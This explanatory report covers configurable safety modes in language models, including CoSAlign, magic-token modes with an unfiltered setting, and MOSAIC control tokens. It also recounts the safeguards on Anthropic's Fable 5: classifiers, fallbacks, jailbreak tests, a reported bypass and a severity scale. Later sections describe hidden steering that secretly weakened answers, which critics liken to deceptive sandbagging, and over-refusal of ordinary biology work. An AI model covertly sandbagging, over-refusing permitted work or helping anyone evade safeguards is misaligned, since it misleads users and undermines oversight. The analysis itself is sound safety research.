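Suppose the three penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. If the policy permits violence, the penalty is 0.1 for writing the stabbing scene and 1 for refusing, so the model learns to write the scene. If the policy forbids violence, the penalty for the scene rises to 3, so the model learns to refuse. The small penalty for permitted risks discourages violence that isn't needed to fulfill the request.

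The team tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 prompts under eight policies, three of which involved risks left out of training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was helpful and whether it followed the policy.

| Method | Familiar policies: helpful, within policy | Familiar policies: helpful, breaks policy | New policies: helpful, within policy | New policies: helpful, breaks policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
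| Policy and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, with the model filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

The remaining answers were refusals or otherwise unhelpful. Many of those refusals were presumably correct, so no model should reach 100% in the first column.

CoSAlign made the model far more useful, but violations nearly tripled on familiar policies. Zhang and colleagues still rate it well ahead of the original model because their scoring lets one helpful answer that obeys the policy offset one helpful violation. That may be fair for a games studio, but a violation could easily matter ten times as much for a children's tutor. With that weight, the model without CoSAlign training would score about 11 points, and the model with it would score 0.

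The team also had people judge answers to 200 handwritten prompts under five realistic policies, including the games studio's and one for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. The CoSAlign model gave helpful answers within the policy 77% of the time and broke the policy 8% of the time. For a Llama model with less safety training, given five examples in the prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. When asked for a story about opening a bar under the publisher's policy, which ruled out alcohol, the CoSAlign model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea.

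*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) extends this approach with a model that reasons through the risk categories before it answers and can respond differently to each one.

### Tokens that select a behaviour

A developer who needs only a few fixed modes can replace the description with a code. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write three responses to each of about 11,000 risky English prompts: a safe and constructive one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. They put a different random string, or "magic token", before each kind of response and trained the model on all three together. The operator's server then adds one of the strings to the system prompt, where users can't see it.

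Across five English test sets, the model responded as follows:

| Mode selected | Safe and constructive | Unsafe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |

The refusing mode rejects harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. One test set has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and the model refused 84% of the total. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones. Si and colleagues intend the mode for requests that a separate classifier has already flagged, so false positives depend mostly on that classifier.

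They also tested wrong and missing strings on a version of the model trained on both American and Chinese policies. Their score gives full marks for a safe, constructive answer and half marks for a refusal. In English the model scored 97.5 with the right string, 90.8 with a random one and 94.0 with no system prompt, while the original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3. A mistake by the operator therefore makes the model somewhat less safe, but doesn't put it into the unfiltered mode.

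*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few control tokens for each restricted subject. These are lists of numbers that take the place of ordinary tokens at the start of the input. They don't correspond to any text, so a user can't type them. The training makes the model refuse requests on the restricted subjects and, on everything else, keeps its probabilities close to what they would be without the control tokens, as measured by KL divergence. It also mixes subjects so that a developer can switch on several at once.

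The subjects were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which a developer might restrict for children. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | One subject: forbidden refused | One subject: others refused | Four subjects: forbidden refused | Four subjects: others refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
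| MOSAIC, five tokens per subject | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

The written rules became much less effective as the team combined them, which is a problem for a developer who plans to write a long policy for a small model. But the comparison favours MOSAIC, because it had trained on requests from the same collection as the test, while the model with written rules had no training for the task. A comparison with fine-tuning is fairer, and MOSAIC's main advantage there is fewer false positives. MOSAIC also needs new training for a new subject, whereas a CoSAlign model can accept a new policy immediately.

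### When other text outweighs the mode

A mode carried as text is a soft constraint, so a long conversation or a persuasive request can outweigh it.

Cohere has tried more than one way of keeping the safety instruction from being overridden. An earlier version included an order to reject any attempt to override it, but the versions for Command R7B and Command A left that order out. Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, seems instead to put the safety rule in a block of instructions that later messages cannot override, above a block of defaults, such as the model's name, that they can. This is based on a full prompt that a user posted on the page for Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, a compressed copy of the model.

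This arrangement is sensible, but the label on the block is also text, and it works only as well as the model's training. Ranking instructions can help stop a user from changing the policy, but it doesn't make the model good at applying a detailed one, which the model also has to learn. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which they believed OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source. When they gave it safety policies in the prompt, its score fell from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222.

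Checking the finished answer adds protection even if other instructions override the mode. In the CoSAlign test, having the model filter its own answers cut violations of new policies from 8.0% to 4.0%, but also reduced the number of useful answers by about a seventh.

### Trusting whoever sets the mode

A mode protects the public only if the developer chooses an appropriate one. Cohere's *Usage Policy* requires developers whose public chatbots interact with minors to add controls such as age verification and content moderation, but Cohere can't always see whether customers fulfil this contractual duty. For example, it has no access to the private deployments it offers, which run on customers' own computers (Cohere, 2025).

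The provider has even less control when the weights are open. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-bf16* offers Command A+ for download under a permissive licence, and anyone who runs it can delete the safety rule from the prompt. That leaves only the protections from training, which further training can weaken, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they removed Llama's safety training.

For hosted models, Zhang and colleagues propose that an authorised person at the customer, such as a safety expert at the games studio, writes the policy and the provider reviews and amends it. End users can reach only the adapted model. This process seems workable for a few large customers but slow for thousands of small ones. Cohere's fixed menu needs no review of this kind because the company wrote both modes itself, but it doesn't allow a rule as specific as the one about severed limbs.

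Controlling who can select the loosest mode matters more as that mode becomes more permissive. Si and colleagues included the unfiltered mode so that a company could test its defences, and they rely on keeping the string that selects it secret. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in safety switch that an operator can set manually, and recommends putting access controls on the switch before deployment. Leaving the unfiltered mode out of any model that serves the public is safer.

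Defaults matter too, because some developers will never change them. If the developer of a children's tutor doesn't set Cohere's safety mode parameter, the tutor runs in contextual mode, the more permissive of the two.

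## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model on dangerous subjects

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a request about hacking or biology during a conversation, a less capable model answers it. Cohere's safety modes instead change the model's instructions, and the developer picks a mode before the conversation starts.

Anthropic had withheld models of this strength from the public since April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans, and the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic then released the model's successor in two versions with the same weights. Those organisations received Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 was released to the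 public with new classifiers around it.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) as subjects that could trigger a switch. Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, and at first did not tell users when the limit applied.

### From a flag to a weaker model

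Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and a help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, together describe how a cybersecurity request changes models:

1. A probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the model's internal activations and screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate language model reads it. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.
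3. In Anthropic's apps, the system runs a blocked request again on a model from the weaker Opus series, which at launch meant Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again.

The probe works on the same kind of internal state as value-filtered decoding, but it only raises an alarm and doesn't change which tokens the model chooses. The larger classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so the whole system adds about 1% to computation, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this design, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with an earlier classifier that judged whole exchanges.

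The classifiers also check the model's output and everything it reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's message is harmless. If the output triggers a classifier, the answer stops partway through.

Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their program receives a refusal with a reason attached and has to handle it.

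A fallback limits harm by sending requests that the classifiers flag to Opus instead of refusing them, so the user gets only the help that a publicly available model can already give. The gap between the two models can be very large. In Anthropic's test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. When the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets an answer, often one that is only slightly worse.

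The switch to the weaker model depends on a flag from the classifiers. In a second test, which involved attacking the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but nobody was trying to evade them. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some of the work.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Much security work is dual use. A company's own staff look for flaws in its software so that they can fix them, and a thief looks for the same flaws to get in. Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories:

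| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
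| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, and treat any block as a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some lawful activities. Security teams regularly practise hiding from detection software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits it because it helps attackers much more than defenders. These classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud or cheating at video games.

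High-risk work has to be judged by who is asking and whether they have permission, which the text doesn't reliably show. The rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do, so the right classification changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also has to judge how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before Fable has found it.

### The written rules for biology

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a document it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow or restrict. (This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*.) According to the original research in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the software developer Willison quotes, the rules guide the generation of synthetic training examples, so researchers can respond to a new threat by updating the rules. For instance, if a rule allowed questions about blood test results, a language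 model would write many such questions, and the classifier would learn from them what an allowed request looks like.

Good rules for biology are hard to write because someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous project in the same terms as legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the germ they want to protect people from.

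Anthropic's solution at launch was to block almost all biology, and its tests gave some reason for caution. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. This suggests that Mythos 5 made up for the missing expertise, though six teams are too few to prove it. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

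### The safety margin and the base rate

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100. Nearly all harmful requests score above 60, but a few score in the 40s. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 30 would catch those few, along with many harmless requests that score between 30 and 60. That band is the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model and expected this to annoy users.

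The margin also limits what some jailbreaks can reach. If a trick makes a request look 20 points safer than it is, a request that should score 45 gets through, but one that should score 90 doesn't. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or other borderline material. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a universal one gets a whole class of them.

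Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of those while flagging 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

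Only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, so a company that banned everyone whose request was flagged would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is much easier to justify. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000, without missing any more harmful requests.

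At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 requests and flags occur at random, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. As a rough comparison, that is about five times the 0.05% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on real traffic. But flags don't occur at random. A novelist might never see one, while a virologist could see them in almost every session, so the average is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder the people they affect most.

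The one harmful request that gets through also matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It later exempted eligible customers while it built a system that stores the data on the customers' own infrastructure.

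### What testers found before the launch

Pre-launch test results were good but not uniform. An automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with the older Opus 4.7. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked on a single task. But participants were attacking Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards, and they couldn't automate their attacks through the API.

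One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when it used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to such requests within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. Resistance to known jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist new ones.

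### The bypass report and the export controls

Complaints about false positives began at once. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally.

A more serious problem came on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

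The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

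Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

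The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would do against others. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix inconvenienced programmers while blocking something several other models would do anyway, so it probably did more to reassure the government than to prevent attacks.

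### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
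- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

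Counting bypasses without considering what they provide would penalise caution, because a company could lower its count by blocking less. A model with a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which creates more ways to get past a block without doing harm. On 10 June, for example, anyone who got Fable 5 to explain protein had technically bypassed a safeguard.

The scale has its own weakness, because a report shows only what a technique has done so far, not the most it could do. If researchers demonstrate a very broad jailbreak on an easy task, the capability gain is zero and assessors don't score its breadth. They can still raise the level, but they would first have to try the technique on harder tasks. In the Amazon case, Haiku's ability to write the same demonstration therefore matters less than whether the technique could also have produced something only Fable could write.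 Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no such abilities.

### Narrowing the margin

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

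An 85% cut would reduce the 9,999 false positives in the earlier example to about 1,500. The share of flagged requests that are harmful would rise from 1% to 6% if the classifier still caught 99 of the 100 harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but that finding is much less precise than the 85% figure.

The next version, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that reduction comes from a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Finding flaws was also most of what the Amazon technique had unlocked.

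The boundary between finding flaws and exploiting them is a sensible one. An attacker has to do both, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, and Epoch's review of public evidence found a major advance in exploit development. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so the policy allows that and withholds exploit development, the ability that had improved most clearly.

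### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Critics had two main, opposing complaints. One was that the safeguards blocked too much. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers because a model promoted for drug discovery passed biology and chemistry questions to an older one. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, noted on the first day that the guardrails triggered often enough for Anthropic to add new API features to handle them.

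The other complaint is that Anthropic released the model too early. On 2 June, a week before the launch, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. At the launch, Anthropic said its safeguards were robust enough for general release. It's hard to see what could have changed in a week, unless the earlier statement meant safeguards that were precise as well as strong, which Fable 5's were not.

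Anthropic answered the first complaint by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, which would have kept everyone from using the model, including people who never ask about biology. The company also considers an answer from Opus much better than a refusal. This is a good argument for a temporary measure, and later updates suggest that Anthropic meant the measure to be temporary. But the argument is less convincing for professional biologists, who still can't use Fable for most of their research. It also doesn't answer the second complaint, because a wide margin only makes a jailbreak harder to find.

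Fallbacks also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, notes in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that some newer models score lower than older ones on biology tests because their safeguards make them refuse the tasks. Anyone who tracks dangerous abilities by testing public models could therefore underestimate those abilities.

### Access for verified professionals

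A classifier can't distinguish a hired security tester from an attacker who claims to be one. Anthropic's two verification programmes therefore check the person or organisation in advance and then relax the classifiers.

The Cyber Verification Program at first reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In August, SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported plans to extend it to more dual-use work, such as confirming that a suspected flaw is real. On 6 October, Anthropic relaunched it with three levels of access, which cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized Access level.

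The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while keeping the other safeguards. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when it launched Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, which announced a discounted plan for academic labs, limited other biologists and chemists to Opus models for the time being.

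Verification works by lowering the share of requests that are harmful. If only one request in a million from vetted laboratories is harmful, the classifier in the earlier example would flag about 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so relaxing the classifier makes sense. The risk then comes from errors in vetting, stolen accounts and dishonest employees. Small laboratories and independent researchers may also find it harder to prove who they are, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

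### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 today

Fable 5.2 is the current public version, and it has the same weights as Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 is the model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. According to Anthropic's help page on Fable and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the two now have very similar settings:

| Request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
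| Everyday health and biology questions | Answers | Answers |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Opus 5 usually answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Secure coding | Answers | Answers |
| Writing exploits, break-in tests | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked, no fallback | Blocked, no fallback |

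The weaker model has safeguards too, and may refuse a request that reaches it.

Anthropic's benchmarks give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce quality. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The gap was larger on a coding test in the previous generation, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. For most technical work, the loss is small on average, but it comes entirely from the tasks that the classifiers flag.

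The Opus series has needed more safeguards as it has improved. When Opus 5 came out in July, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2.

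A fallback model must be weak enough to be safe and good enough to be useful, and new models are soon too capable for that role. In cybersecurity, Anthropic still falls back to Opus 4.8, as it did at the June launch, so unverified security testers have gained little from the releases since.

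## Fable 5's undisclosed limits on help with AI development

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking or biology, the user sees a notice that a weaker model has taken over. In the original system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that at launch Fable 5 would instead keep answering requests about developing frontier language models, but less effectively, and that users would not be able to see the change.

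Anthropic replaced that passage two days later, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The limits covered work such as building pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and longest stage of training), splitting training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

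Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

The policy was public, on page 13 of a 319-page document, but Anthropic kept secret when it applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement left out this safeguard. The announcement listed the other subjects that trigger a switch and promised that users would always be told.

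### Changed prompts and small added weights

Anthropic named three methods for weakening an answer: prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It gave no details on how it used them. With each method, the system first has to detect the subject of the request.

Suppose a user asks why a training run on 1,000 chips keeps stalling. The system could change the prompt by adding a hidden instruction to give only textbook advice. Cohere's safety modes also work by adding text, but the developer chooses the mode. A hidden instruction is a soft constraint, so the model might not follow it or might mention it in the answer.

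Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A common version, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The extra weights take little storage, and a provider can create a topic-aware mode by applying them only to flagged requests. To make Fable 5 less useful on one subject, Anthropic would presumably have had to train the extra weights on examples of less useful answers.

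### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal state to change its behaviour. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a standard way to make one for refusals. Researchers record the model's internal state at the end of prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, then subtract the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. Adding the difference to the state makes a refusal more likely. Anthropic would have needed a vector that makes the model's help weaker instead.

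Steering every request would affect harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solve this with two vectors. The condition vector, c, detects the subject, and the behaviour vector, v, changes the answer. If h is the model's internal state, the basic rule is:

new h = h + α × v, if the similarity between h and c is above θ

Otherwise h stays the same. The setting α controls the steering strength, and θ is the cut-off. The similarity depends on the angle between h and c, and runs from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they lie along the same line.

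The states in the team's models have between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let c be (1, 0), v be (−1, 2), α be 2 and θ be 0.6. A question about training a language model produces the state (4, 3), which has length 5. Its similarity to c is 4/5 = 0.8, which is above θ, so the system changes the state to (4, 3) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (2, 7). A question about soup produces the state (5, 12), which has length 13. Its similarity to c is 5/13 ≈ 0.38, which is below θ, so the system leaves the state unchanged.

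The system checks the condition once, as the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the system adds v at every token of the answer. In some layers the comparison has to be reversed, so that the system steers when the similarity is below the threshold. With Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the threshold was 0.048.

### What conditional steering achieved

Lee and colleagues found the condition vector using 4,050 harmful prompts written by a model and the same number of harmless ones. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of willing answers. They then chose the layer and cut-off for the condition with an automatic search and set the steering strength by hand.

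They tested seven open-weight models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the refusal rate for three of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
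| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of seven | 43.8% | 93.0% | 84.0% | 1.8% | 85.4% | 3.6% |

Constant steering made the models nearly useless for ordinary questions. Steering only when a condition was met kept about four-fifths of the gain on harmful prompts and raised refusals of harmless ones by just 1.9 percentage points on average.

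Even a rise of 1.9 points means about 190 extra refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. Anthropic expected its safeguard to affect only three requests in 10,000, whether correctly or not, so its detector would have had to be much more selective.

Its task was also harder. The harmless prompts in the experiment were everyday instructions, which are easy to distinguish from requests for insults or crimes. When Lee and colleagues tried to restrict a model to a single subject, the method worked less well for subjects that resembled others, such as legal opinions, than for more distinct ones, such as hate speech. Frontier AI development overlaps with ordinary programming, academic machine learning and safety research, so a detector will probably make many mistakes near the boundary.

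### Side effects on other answers

The experiment counted refusals and did not measure the quality of the answers, so it could not show whether a model that accepts a harmless question answers it worse. Lee and colleagues note that strong steering can make a model incoherent, while weak steering may do nothing.

Early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had side effects in Mythos 5, causing repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic reports that with the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than without the safeguards. This does not show that the model's other answers were as good as before. Anthropic said it expected minimal effects beyond the targeted subject, but the system card gives no test results to support this.

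### The reversal

The backlash began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and a former employee who had co-led its work on an AI scientist. Developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

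Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguards. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it would have needed time to make one robust. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the rest of the statement, in which Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers.

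### The case for hiding a limit

An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request and try again. Automated attacks depend on a clear signal like this after each attempt. A somewhat weaker answer is much harder to interpret. If the provider has to show a notice, it needs a wider safety margin, with more false positives, to get the same protection.

Hiding the limit can therefore be better for most users, judged only by the answers they get. thezvi makes this point, although he thinks the policy was a serious mistake.

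Keeping the limits secret probably worked best against people Anthropic had little reason to fear. Anthropic later said its main targets were foreign adversaries, according to thezvi. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected a Chinese lab to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another replied that a lab that had never seen the full-strength model might have nothing to compare them with. That objection is fair, but a large lab can at least run the same task many times and test the results against other models, which a student with one failed experiment can't do.

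*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also raises the awkward question of why, if hidden limits resist attacks better, Anthropic didn't use them to restrict help with hacking, where a bypass seems more dangerous. The company's explanation suggests that it used hidden limits partly to avoid delaying the launch.

### The case against secrecy

Language models make many mistakes without any interference. In one of Lee and colleagues' published examples, a small model asked to name two countries that use the euro began its list with the European Union. The request was harmless, and the condition seems to have left the model unsteered. A user who knew that hidden steering was possible could not have told this ordinary error from a deliberate limit.

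This uncertainty can spoil research results. Suppose a scientist asks Fable 5 to write the code for comparing two training methods, and the system weakens its help with the newer one. The newer method might lose only because its settings were poor, and the scientist would publish a false conclusion. This could happen even if the system planted no errors. Anthropic never said it would plant any, and it promised that Claude would still respond helpfully. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried that academics testing the model's abilities might unknowingly measure the weakened version.

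Users also can't report false positives that are hidden from them. After the reversal, another commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notification. The loss was evidently small, but because the switch was visible, the user could report it. Anthropic asked users to report such false positives so that it could improve the classifiers.

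A hidden limit can reduce trust in the model even among people whose requests it never affects. thezvi suggests comparing a visible limit on 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate, with a hidden one that makes people worry about 3% of requests. In a million requests, the visible limit would weaken 3,000 answers, while the hidden one would weaken 300 but make people doubt 30,000. The figures are invented, but the comparison is useful because a false positive rate doesn't count the people who stop relying on correct answers.

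### A conflict with Anthropic's own commitments

*Claude's Constitution* asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the constitution's warning against "deceptively sandbagging", which means secretly giving a worse answer than the model could. Fable 5's hidden limits plausibly produced this behaviour, which Anthropic trains Claude to avoid.

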